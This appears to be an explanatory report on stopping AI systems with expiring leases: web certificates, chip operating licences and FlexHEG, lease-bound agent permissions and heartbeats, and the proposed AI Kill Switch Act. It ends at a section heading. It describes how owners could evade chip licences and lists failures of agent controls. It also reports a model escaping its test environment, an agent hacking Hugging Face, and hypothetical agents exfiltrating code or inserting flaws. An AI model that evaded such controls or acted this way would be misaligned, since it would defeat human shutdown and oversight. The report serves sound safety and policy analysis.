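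Current versions of the renewal programs use ACME Renewal Information (ARI), which lets the certificate authority tell each program when to renew. If the authority shortens its certificates' lifetimes, the programs adjust without any change to their settings. Let's Encrypt also advises setting up alerts for renewals that do not happen on time.

Short-lived certificates make sites depend on the authority working whenever they need to renew. If an authority went down for four days, hardly any sites with 47-day certificates would be affected, but every six-day certificate due for renewal in the first 16 hours would expire before the authority returned. Outages of this length are rare. On 11 November 2026, Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026) told customers to pause some certificate changes, and certificates already in use were unaffected. An authority may also suspend issuance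 deliberately, as GoDaddy did in October 2026 while it corrected its documentation.

Renewal also depends on certificate transparency logs, public records of new certificates that let site owners spot ones they did not request. Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more log entries. Feisty Duck's *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days* reports that many logs were already having trouble handling the load, and that three malfunctioned and had to close in one month.

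### What keeps running after expiry

When a web certificate expires, browsers refuse to connect to the server or at least warn users against it. The server keeps running and can still answer any program that ignores the expiry date. Browsers check the certificate when they open a connection, so a connection that is already open can continue after the certificate expires. O2's network did stop, but only because Ericsson's software failed when its own certificate expired.

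Certificate authorities could cut off customers who reach an AI company's models through a browser by refusing to renew the company's web certificates. The cutoff would begin when the current certificates expired, which would be 16 to 47 days after the refusal under the 2029 limit if the company renewed on Certbot's schedule. All of the many authorities that browsers trust would have to refuse, because the company needs a certificate from only one.

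A training run would be harder still to reach this way, because the public's browsers don't need to trust it. Its machines can identify one another with certificates from the company's own certificate authority. Feisty Duck expects some companies to move their internal systems to private authorities anyway, to avoid automating renewal.

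## AI chips that stop without a renewed licence

Training an AI system requires chips but not a certificate that the public's browsers trust, so several researchers have proposed putting the lease in the chip itself. The chip would need an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, to compute at all or to run at full speed. When the licence ran out, the chip itself would stop or slow the work, without anyone outside having to notice the expiry.

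### Nvidia's leased licences

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already leases permission to use some of its software. Its virtual GPU software divides a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, among several virtual machines. Each machine needs a licence, which it borrows over the network from a licence server in Nvidia's cloud or on the customer's premises.

Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* lists a default lease of one day, and customers can choose any term from 10 minutes to 7 days. In an example from Nvidia's manual for the licence server, a machine with a one-day lease renews after 20% of the term, or every 4.8 hours. If a renewal fails, the machine has 19.2 hours left to reconnect. With a 10-minute lease and the same setting, it would have 8 minutes.

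A virtual machine that starts without a licence slows down in stages:

| Time since start-up | Graphics | Programs that use CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second | Stop working |

Most AI programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, so the last stage would end AI work on that machine.

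These times are measured from start-up. A machine that started with a licence can lose contact with the server for up to a day before it shows a warning that the licence has expired. The licence is then invalid on that machine, and the server can lease it to another machine. In the one-day example, an administrator who refused renewal would wait between 19.2 and 24 hours for the licence to expire, and perhaps longer for CUDA to stop. Full speed returns when the machine gets a new licence, although some programs may need a restart.

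Nvidia would have less control than the customer's administrators. A licence server on the customer's premises has no connection to Nvidia and works from a file that the customer downloads. Since version 3.4 of the licence system, that file has been valid for three years, so the server might keep renewing leases long after Nvidia had decided to stop. For some uses of the software, no server checks for a licence, and Nvidia relies on its contract with the customer.

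Customers can run up to nine licence servers, with one serving licences and the others on standby in case it fails. Nvidia reported 100.0% uptime for its cloud licence service over the 90 days to 19 April 2025, but 90 days is too short to reveal much about rare, long outages. A machine can also be stopped by mistake while the server is working. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a machine cannot get a licence if its clock and the server's differ by more than 10 minutes. The rule guards against clock tampering, but a common cause of the error is a computer that missed a daylight saving change.

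*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comparable scheme for hardware, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Companies built these systems to sell products, and a customer who cheats risks a dispute with a supplier. A lease meant to halt dangerous AI work would have to withstand cheating by owners who have far more to gain from it.

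### The operating licence

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed licensing the whole chip to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. Under the proposal, each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that checked for up-to-date firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. Where the rules required it, the module would also check for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip.

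The authority could withhold renewal if it learned that the owner had obtained the chip illegally, or if the owner refused a legally required check. A smuggled chip would then work only until its last licence ran out.

CNAS says chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. The main gap is security against a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip, since most commercial designs don't treat the owner as an attacker. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close this gap in 18 months to 4 years. In the meantime, they could put an early version in the firmware of chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. The next step would be chips that show signs of tampering, which would help where inspectors can visit. Later chips would resist tampering.

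In November 2023, according to CNAS (2024), the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. This early demonstration tested only part of the idea, because controlling access to one model is a smaller task than stopping a chip from computing at all.

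*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends licensing through firmware, but only as a supplement to export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That is an easier goal than an emergency stop. A smuggled chip that runs for a month before its licence expires is still a poor investment, but a month would be far too long if an AI system on the chip were attacking other computers.

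### A licence counted in clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a chipmaker could add such a licence to existing chips through a firmware update. Researchers call the approach offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without connecting to the regulator.

Each licence is a small file that contains the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs it. The chip checks the signature and the ID, and confirms the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance, which falls as the clock ticks. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for another licence. If there is none, it stays halted until it receives one.

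Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in 500,000 seconds, or just under 6 days.

The chip can store several licences, which keeps an outage at the regulator from interrupting work. But the spares also delay a deliberate stop. With one full licence of this size in use and two in reserve, the chip could run for more than 17 days after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie expects some owners would hoard licences for this situation. The regulator could limit hoarding by issuing more licences only after the chip provided signed evidence that it had used its old ones.

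A shortage of secure memory may rule out short licences. The chip needs a permanent record of used licences that its owner cannot reset, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for it. If a chip had 100 bits and used one for each licence, every licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years (5 × 365 ÷ 100). Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a request containing random data and wait for a signed reply. It would then not need to record old licences, but it would have to reach the regulator every time it started up.

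Petrie accepts that a determined owner might defeat a firmware lock by tampering with the hardware, but hopes that the methods would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips needed for a large training run.

### Why FlexHEG relies on expiry

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious system called FlexHEG. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect them. It could prove facts about the work to outsiders, such as how much computing went into training a model, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, including a requirement for an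 operating licence.

Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to shut down a chip remotely. The chip's owner controls its network connection and can shield it from radio signals, so the owner can block an order to stop. But if the owner blocks licence renewals, the chip stops when its current licence expires, so the owner has a reason to let them through.

The argument applies only to remote stops against an owner who resists, because officials who can enter the building can cut the power, and a cooperative owner will obey an order. The argument also assumes that the owner cannot alter the device. The FlexHEG enclosure would respond to tampering by wiping the chip's secret keys, and could also disable the chip permanently. This response would be kept separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

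FlexHEG would also contain a second lease. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. These updates would let the authority repair faults and change the rules, and the authority could shorten the interval when necessary.

### Uses that no authority could switch off

An authority that can halt every chip has great power over the people who depend on them. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that a chip could still allow a basic set of uses after its licence expires. Nobody could withdraw this "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights.

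One version would allow any work on a group of chips too small to do anything very dangerous. The guarantee processors would have to confirm that the group was small and that its outside connections were too slow for it to be part of a larger one. Another version would allow particular programs that an authority had signed as safe, such as a popular AI model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that only run finished models might then need no licence, and owners would apply for one to develop new models.

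The baseline would make false stops much less harmful. If the authority failed by accident, a hospital could keep using an approved model while training runs waited. But the baseline permission is permanent, so letting licences expire would not stop an approved model that people later discovered might be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because owners could decline the update.

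Expiry can also lift a restriction. FlexHEG would let an owner bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, perhaps in return for the same promise from a rival. If the owner didn't renew the commitment, the chips would be free of the rule when the period ended. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties renew well before then, which would give the others some warning if one of them meant to drop out.

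### Thousands of locks on one chip

FlexHEG depends on one enclosure and one guarantee processor for each chip or group of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small locks into the chip itself. Each lock, called a security block, would perform a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data.

A block gets its permission as follows:

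1. The block generates a random number of 128 bits, called a nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the owner's network.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each nonce and returns them.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into its circuit, and checks that the licence matches its nonce.
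5. If both are correct, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs.
7. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip's work.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, since the block will have generated a new number by then. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so this type of block holds no secret to steal.

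Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need to find only one gap in a computer system while its defenders have to close them all. To run a chip without permission, an attacker would have to overcome most of its blocks without damaging the working circuits around them, and then do the same on each additional chip. Petrie mainly considers a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A government with its own chip experts would be harder to stop. The threats include physical tampering, weaknesses in the cryptography and sabotage during manufacture. Petrie's proposed defences include mixing several block designs on the same chip, so that one flaw would not unlock it, and dismantling a sample of finished chips to inspect them.

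The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is a signature-checking circuit of roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, this comes to 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors, could hold 10,000 blocks in about 0.5% of its area (10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion).

Besides taking up area, thousands of blocks placed among the working circuits could complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in the blocks could halt chips that have a valid licence. Petrie expects that designers could manage this with the methods they already use for other ready-made components.

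### The traffic in licences

Each block needs its own licences, so the authority would have to sign a great many. In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That makes 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second (2 billion ÷ 86,400). With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the rate would be ten times higher.

Over five years, the authority would sign about 3.65 trillion licences. The footnote gives a total ten times as large, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the difference has no practical effect. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>.

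The chips would send out little data. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip each time, or about 20 gigabytes a day for a million chips. Some owners may object to any outgoing channel, especially in data centres that they keep off the internet for security, because it could leak other information.

Recovering from a long outage would be harder. If the licences on all million chips had run out, the chips would need a billion new ones at once. An authority built for the average rate of 23,000 a second would take 12 hours to issue them, and longer if requests timed out and had to be repeated, as happened at Amazon in October 2025. To restart every chip within an hour, it would have to sign about 278,000 a second. O'Gara and colleagues say that checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips still needs research.

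### Counting operations instead of hours

The security blocks count operations, so unlike Gray and Cheriton's leases, they do not need a clock. An owner cannot prolong a licence by slowing a clock, and a wrongly set clock cannot stop a chip.

The authority cannot know when a chip will stop, because the licence limits how much more work the chip can do, not how long it can run. Suppose an allowance covers three days of work at full speed. A chip that is busy a quarter of the time will take 12 days to use it up, and an idle chip can keep it for as long as it has power. Large training runs keep their chips busy, so they would halt roughly on schedule. An AI agent that used the same chips lightly could continue for much longer after the authority had refused renewal. The licence is therefore useful for limiting the training of a new model, but it does little to limit an attack that needs little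 computing.

The blocks on one chip would also use up their allowance at different speeds, because some are used more than others. The chip would stop working properly when its busiest essential block ran out, so the authority would have to account for that block when setting the allowance.

Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which track elapsed time more closely because the clock ticks even when the chip is mostly idle. O'Gara and colleagues mention other quantities a chip could measure, including energy, data sent to memory and elapsed time. A licence based on elapsed time would expire at a known hour, but its security would again depend on a clock that the owner could not alter.

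### Power cuts during an outage

Every security block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on, so the designers do not have to store the allowance in memory that survives a power loss and that the owner cannot rewrite. A chip that loses power therefore cannot resume until it reaches the authority, however much allowance it had before.

Suppose two data centres each have enough allowance for three days of full-speed work when the authority breaks down for a day:

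| Time | First data centre | Second data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 PM | The authority goes down and the work continues | The authority goes down and the work continues |
| Monday, 2 PM | The work continues | The power fails for one minute and every allowance resets to zero |
| Tuesday, 1 PM | The authority returns and the chips renew without having stopped | The authority returns and the chips can request licences and restart |

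The second data centre loses 23 hours of work to a one-minute power cut. Spare licences would not help, because each block generates a new nonce after the restart and rejects licences issued for the old nonce. A chip with Petrie's firmware lock would also lose the rest of its current licence, but could restart with a stored spare.

Backup generators make power cuts rare, but a storm or an attack could interrupt both the power and the connection to the authority. While the authority was down, operators would also have to postpone any maintenance that required switching chips off.

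Petrie sketches a variant that might reduce the problem. Instead of a random number, each block would use its own ID combined with a permanently stored count of the licences it had used. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory in every block. Since the authority would know the next number in advance, it could in principle sign spare licences before an outage. The spares would also delay a deliberate stop, as they do in the firmware design.

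The reset lets an authority that knows where the chips are stop them quickly by briefly cutting their power, which erases any allowance they had left. The owner could start a generator, but the chips would not compute again without new licences. Chips in an unknown location would run until they had used up their allowance.

To deal with accidental loss of contact, Petrie proposes licences that last for days. This would give engineers time to restore the connection, or to send the nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on a storage device. Such licences would prevent most false stops, since the outages at Google and Amazon in 2025 lasted hours. They would not help chips that restarted during the outage, and they would let the owner keep using the chips for days after a renewal was deliberately refused.

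### Lost and stolen signing keys

The authority signs licences with a private key, and the system depends on keeping that key both available and secret. If an accident or an attacker destroyed every copy, no one could issue another licence. The chips would use up their allowances and then stop permanently, because the matching public key is built into their circuits. Petrie proposes storing encrypted backups in several distant places, using hardware security modules (devices built to protect keys) and controlling access to the sites.

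A thief who copied the key could defeat the off-switch on every chip that accepted signatures made with it. Mozilla could reject the eMudhra certificates after their keys leaked, but nobody can change the public key built into a finished block. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft would expose only one batch.

Backups of a signing key make its loss less likely but give thieves more copies to steal. Requiring several signatures reduces both risks. Suppose five bodies each hold their own key, and a chip accepts a licence signed by any three of them. Licences could still be issued if two keys were lost, and a thief with two keys could not issue one. Petrie recommends this kind of arrangement in both designs and mentions two-thirds of the approved regulators as a possible threshold.

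With a firmware lock, the chipmaker's own key needs the same protection, because anyone who had it could approve firmware without the lock. Petrie would also prefer that the chipmaker not decide who gets a licence, since refusing customers would hurt its reputation. The chipmaker could still distribute the licences from its existing servers.

### Existing chips and older ones

Firmware is the only quick way to add a lock to chips already in use. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the three most important features: it can verify that its firmware is genuine, it can prevent a return to older versions, and it has secure memory that survives a loss of power. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. Petrie roughly estimates that a chipmaker could build a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and could deploy it within a year.

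Owners would still have to install the firmware update. A government could require them to, or a chipmaker could make the update a condition of the warranty. Regulators could also make future purchases depend on it, and the chips could supply signed proof that they had the new firmware. These measures would work best on companies that want to keep buying chips openly. Someone who already had smuggled chips would have good reason to keep the old firmware.

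FlexHEG could also start with partial measures. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras protecting the hardware. They expect the full version to take several years.

Manufacturers would have to design security blocks into a new generation of chips, because no update can add them to a finished chip. That design work takes years, and the new chips would then have to replace the old. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had the blocks, chips without them would provide half of the total computing power 10 months after the change, a quarter after 20 months and a sixteenth after 40.

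The older chips would make up a shrinking share of the total but would be as powerful as before. An owner who expected a licensing rule could stockpile them, and a country able to make advanced chips could produce new ones without the lock. CNAS points out that only a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a small group could agree to include the mechanism in all of those chips. Petrie and colleagues still expect that determined groups will always be able to find some chips without it.

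## AI agents with expiring permissions

A licence on a chip may not restrain an AI agent, because deleting files or sending a payment takes little computing. Several research papers from 2026 instead propose leases on the permissions that agents use to act on other systems. When a lease lapses, those systems refuse the agent's requests, much as browsers reject an expired certificate.

### How an agent acts

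The model inside an agent only produces text. To change a file or pay a bill, it writes a request in a set format, and the program running the agent sends the request to the right service with a credential, such as an access token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the permission behind such a request from the user who assigns the task, through the agent a company has set up and any sub-agents given parts of the task, to the service that receives the request. That service may be able to tell that the token is valid but not whether the user wanted this particular action.

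Tokens often allow far more than the task needs. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One type of token lets it use about 40 tools in every code repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools.

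Agents also work fast. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) estimates that an agent could make about 6,000 unauthorised calls if the withdrawal of its permission took 60 seconds to reach the services it uses.

### Short leases for reading and writing

In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, an agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others on leases. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. The maximum length is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight. Reading has a weight of 1 and can be leased for up to 60 minutes, writing has a weight of 3 and can be leased for up to 20, and changing settings has a weight of 9 and can be leased for less than 7.

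Each permission the agent holds also draws on a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the service that issues the credentials revokes all the agent's permissions. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden however much budget remains. An agent that has read both untrusted text and private data, for example, cannot then write to a public repository.

In the worked example, an agent has to repair a program in a public repository. Holding read and write permission together costs 12 units a minute, so 20 minutes costs 240. Holding read permission for 6 minutes to find the fault, then adding write permission for 6 minutes to fix it, costs 93.

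In another example, a hidden instruction makes the agent collect its user's private code. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and loses access to all eight at least 42 minutes before the leases would have ended. The rule on combinations stops it from publishing the code. But it has access to each repository for at least 11 minutes, and copying private data can take seconds.

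Both examples come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that real agents would respond to these prices.

Existing credentials may also outlast the lease. The GitHub tokens that Parkinson and colleagues suggest using last an hour, so enforcing a 20-minute lease would require either a message revoking the token or an intermediary that stopped passing on requests. If the issuer relied on a message and crashed before sending it, the token would keep working for 40 minutes after the lease ended.

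### One valid lease for every action

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider agents that change while they work, for example by adding tools or learning new routines. The user sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. The agent can earn wider permission up to that ceiling through evidence such as passing tests, but no evidence can raise the ceiling. If the agent changes in a way the user did not allow for, a monitor suspends its permission, even if every action would still be within the ceiling.

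Every protected action must fall under exactly one valid lease. Suppose an agent has one lease to read a confidential file and another to send data to an outside server. A single command that uploads the file needs both permissions, so neither lease covers it and the monitor refuses it. The agent could still read the file under one lease and send its contents in a separate action under the other. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their guarantee covers individual actions but not the flow of information between them.

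When an agent delegates, the child's lease covers only what the parent's lease and the subtask have in common:

| | Parent's lease | Subtask | Child's lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | A and B | B and C | B |
| Kinds of action | Read and write | Read | Read |
| Number of protected actions | 20 | 50 | 20 |

These leases count actions instead of time, so a child with 15 actions left could use them a week later unless the designer added a time limit. The rule also caps each child separately, so five children with 20 actions each could take 100 actions in total unless the system charged their actions to the parent. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes CapLease, a design that does this by using up or reserving part of the parent's allowance when it creates a child.

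Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the user's ceiling by changing itself, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Every protected action must pass through a monitor that the agent cannot alter, and the monitor must not underestimate what an action can do. In their example of how the guarantee otherwise fails, an agent adds a network tool without the monitor detecting it, then runs a permitted local test that sends its output to an outside server. The monitor registers only a local test and approves it every time. The paper is entirely formal, with no tests on running agents.

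### Heartbeats for groups of agents

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes an agent that sends 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software and then starts introducing security flaws. The operator shuts down the main agent, but the sub-agents keep changing the code because their tokens last an hour.

Deochake's remedy makes each child's credential depend on heartbeats from its parent:

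1. The parent signs a new heartbeat every 10 seconds and sends it to its children.
2. A child that wants to use a service attaches a recent heartbeat and signs a random number from the service, to prove that it has its own key.
3. The service checks both signatures and the age of the heartbeat. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.
4. If the parent stops, the last heartbeat becomes too old, and services refuse the child within about 40 seconds.

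As with other leases, child agents can be stopped without a shutdown order reaching them. But in a hierarchy with several levels, a middle agent must also stop signing heartbeats when its own parent's heartbeats stop, or services must check the heartbeats at every level above an agent.

Deochake tested this in a sandbox on running agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Five worker agents were calling tools continuously when Deochake killed their main agent. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, which had a 20-second limit in this test, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by cutting the workers off sooner. In a larger test with 49 agents on four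 levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement by comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with a 5-minute credential, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

Lost messages caused few false stops in a simulation of 100 child agents. When 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Reducing the maximum age of a heartbeat from 30 seconds to 10 raised this to 1.11%. It would be far more disruptive if the parent crashed, because all its children would lose access in well under a minute. The parent can hand out heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but this has the same drawback as spare chip licences.

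The method depends on accurate clocks and a secret signing key. If a service's clock is 30 seconds behind, a child can continue for up to 70 seconds after its parent stops. As with certificates, an attacker who steals the signing key can use it until services stop accepting it.

Some agent heartbeats only report status. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent "unreachable" and notifies observers after receiving nothing from it for two and a half heartbeat intervals. As with Kubernetes, the agent may still be working.

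### Work that remains after the lease

Suppose a coding agent receives a 20-minute write lease at noon to repair a program and release the new version. By 12:20 it has delegated some of the work and scheduled the rest. The lapse affects each part differently:

| What the agent has left behind | What happens after 12:20 |
|---|---|
| Its own request to change the code | The service refuses it |
| A child agent with a one-hour token issued at 12:10 | It can continue until 1:10 PM |
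| A child agent that needs the parent's heartbeats | It can continue until about 40 seconds after the heartbeats stop |
| A queued job to publish the program at 12:30 | It runs if the queue service uses its own credentials |
| A payment that a service accepted at 12:19 | It goes through |

The child that needs heartbeats is cut off only if the parent's lease also controls those heartbeats. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes the more general rule that an agent may use only permissions that everyone above it in the chain still has, so a permission that expires for the parent also expires for the child.

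Zhu and Wang set out what else must happen before anyone can say the activity has ended. The issuer must retire the old permission so that nobody can derive a new one from it. Each service that could act on the old permission must then block it at the point where an action becomes final. Each must also account for everything it had already accepted, including timers, reservations and queued jobs. Finally, someone must match the messages services sent with those others received, because two services can both look idle while a message is travelling between them.

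Retiring the permission is not enough by itself to stop all work. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, retiring it prevented new grants, but a job already scheduled still ran because the receiving service had no block in place. A child agent that also works for another user can continue, but only under that user's permission.

The procedure reports that the permission's effects have ended, that some remain active, or that their status is unknown. If an outside service cannot show what it is still doing, the status stays unknown no matter how long the operator waits. An expired lease counts as evidence that the effects have ended only if the clock is trustworthy, the possible error and delay have known limits, and the lease covers any work derived from it.

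Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never wrongly reports an end if their assumptions hold. Their program gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, and a separate checker rejected 44 records they had deliberately altered. But the tests ran locally without a real cloud provider, so they do not show that real services could supply the necessary evidence.

The software that runs agents can also let actions go ahead when the agent should have stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five let a person approve an action before it happens, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead while the agent was supposedly paused. Some frameworks also completed actions after reporting a cancellation or timeout.

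In 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, an action got through in this way. The fault did not appear in more natural tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is to route every action through a separate program. This blocked all the faults he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but the program cannot stop actions that bypass it.

Renewal can also restore a permission that the agent has already used. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user approves one payment of $500. The payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again, receives a new token and pays twice. In 10,152 trials that deliberately left the outcome of an action unclear, agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, since most actions return a clear result.

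CapLease prevents this by recording how often the agent has used the approval, whatever token it presents. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate actions, as long as the receiving service could recognise a repeated request. CapLease blocks an action if the user withdraws permission before it starts, but an action already under way can finish. *HearthNet* (2026), a design for agents that run smart homes, rejects commands from a restarted agent whose lease has expired, and the agent must request a new one.

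### Approving without looking

Short leases could wear people out if a person had to renew each one. With 20-minute leases, one agent would need 24 approvals over an eight-hour day, and 50 agents would need 1,200. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" may miss the rare request that matters. Khan notes that even a pause that works perfectly cannot ensure that the person decides well.

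Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner set limits in advance, so that the issuer could grant most leases automatically. Only requests beyond those limits would reach the owner, grouped into a single decision. In the simulated attack, the owner received one request for access to 22 private repositories, which would look odd for an agent meant to summarise issues. The explanation would come from the issuer's records, because an attacker might control what the agent reports. If the owner did not answer within 30 minutes, the request would lapse.

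This should reduce the number of prompts, but no one has tested whether people would then catch more bad requests. Parkinson and colleagues propose a study to find out. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling offers some protection if people approve requests carelessly, though a user could set the ceiling too high.

A drawback of automatic renewal is that agents no longer stop when their operator is absent. Deochake's heartbeats continue until someone notices a problem and shuts down the parent. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting heartbeats run automatically within a longer lease that a person must renew each day.

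### An agent that cannot act may still be computing

In another of Deochake's tests, a worker agent had instructions to ignore authentication errors and keep going. After the shutdown, its model tried ten more actions, and the services refused all of them. The agent could no longer affect those services, but its model was still running. Tallam likewise describes a system that controls what an agent may do but not how its model behaves.

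Such a model could still work with data it had already read and produce text for a person to act on. It could also resume its actions if someone renewed the lease.

A lease could also cover an agent's use of its model. Many agents reach their model through an online service. That service could check the lease and refuse to run the model for an agent whose lease had lapsed, while still running it for other customers. An agent with its own copy of the model would not need the service, so stopping its computation would require control of the machine or its chips.

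## Laws on shutting down AI and who could withhold renewal

A lease can stop an AI system only if somebody has the power to refuse renewal. The main shutdown measures that politicians in the United States and Britain put forward in 2026 rely instead on orders to stop. Only one of them, California's executive order, is in force, and it binds state agencies, not AI companies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

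Ted Lieu, a Democratic U.S. congressman from California, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. The week before Lieu introduced it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment, and the AI company Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had hacked it.

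The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would review these definitions every year.

Any of four events would count as an incident:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
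- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

Only the second requires someone to have been harmed, so officials could sometimes act early. But they would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determine that an incident had occurred. The bill also excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack occurred during an internal evaluation, so a company in the same position might argue that the department had no power to act. The department could reply that a model attacking another company is no longer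 in a test.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection. The bill sets no deadline for the halt itself.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

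Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company covered would have revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in $20 million in about three and a half hours and might prefer to pay rather than comply. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine. A company that found a technical defect, perhaps in the shutdown mechanism, would have 30 days to fix it without penalty.

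In an August report, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In late October, the bill was still in committee, with 12 cosponsors and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### California's order and the November plan

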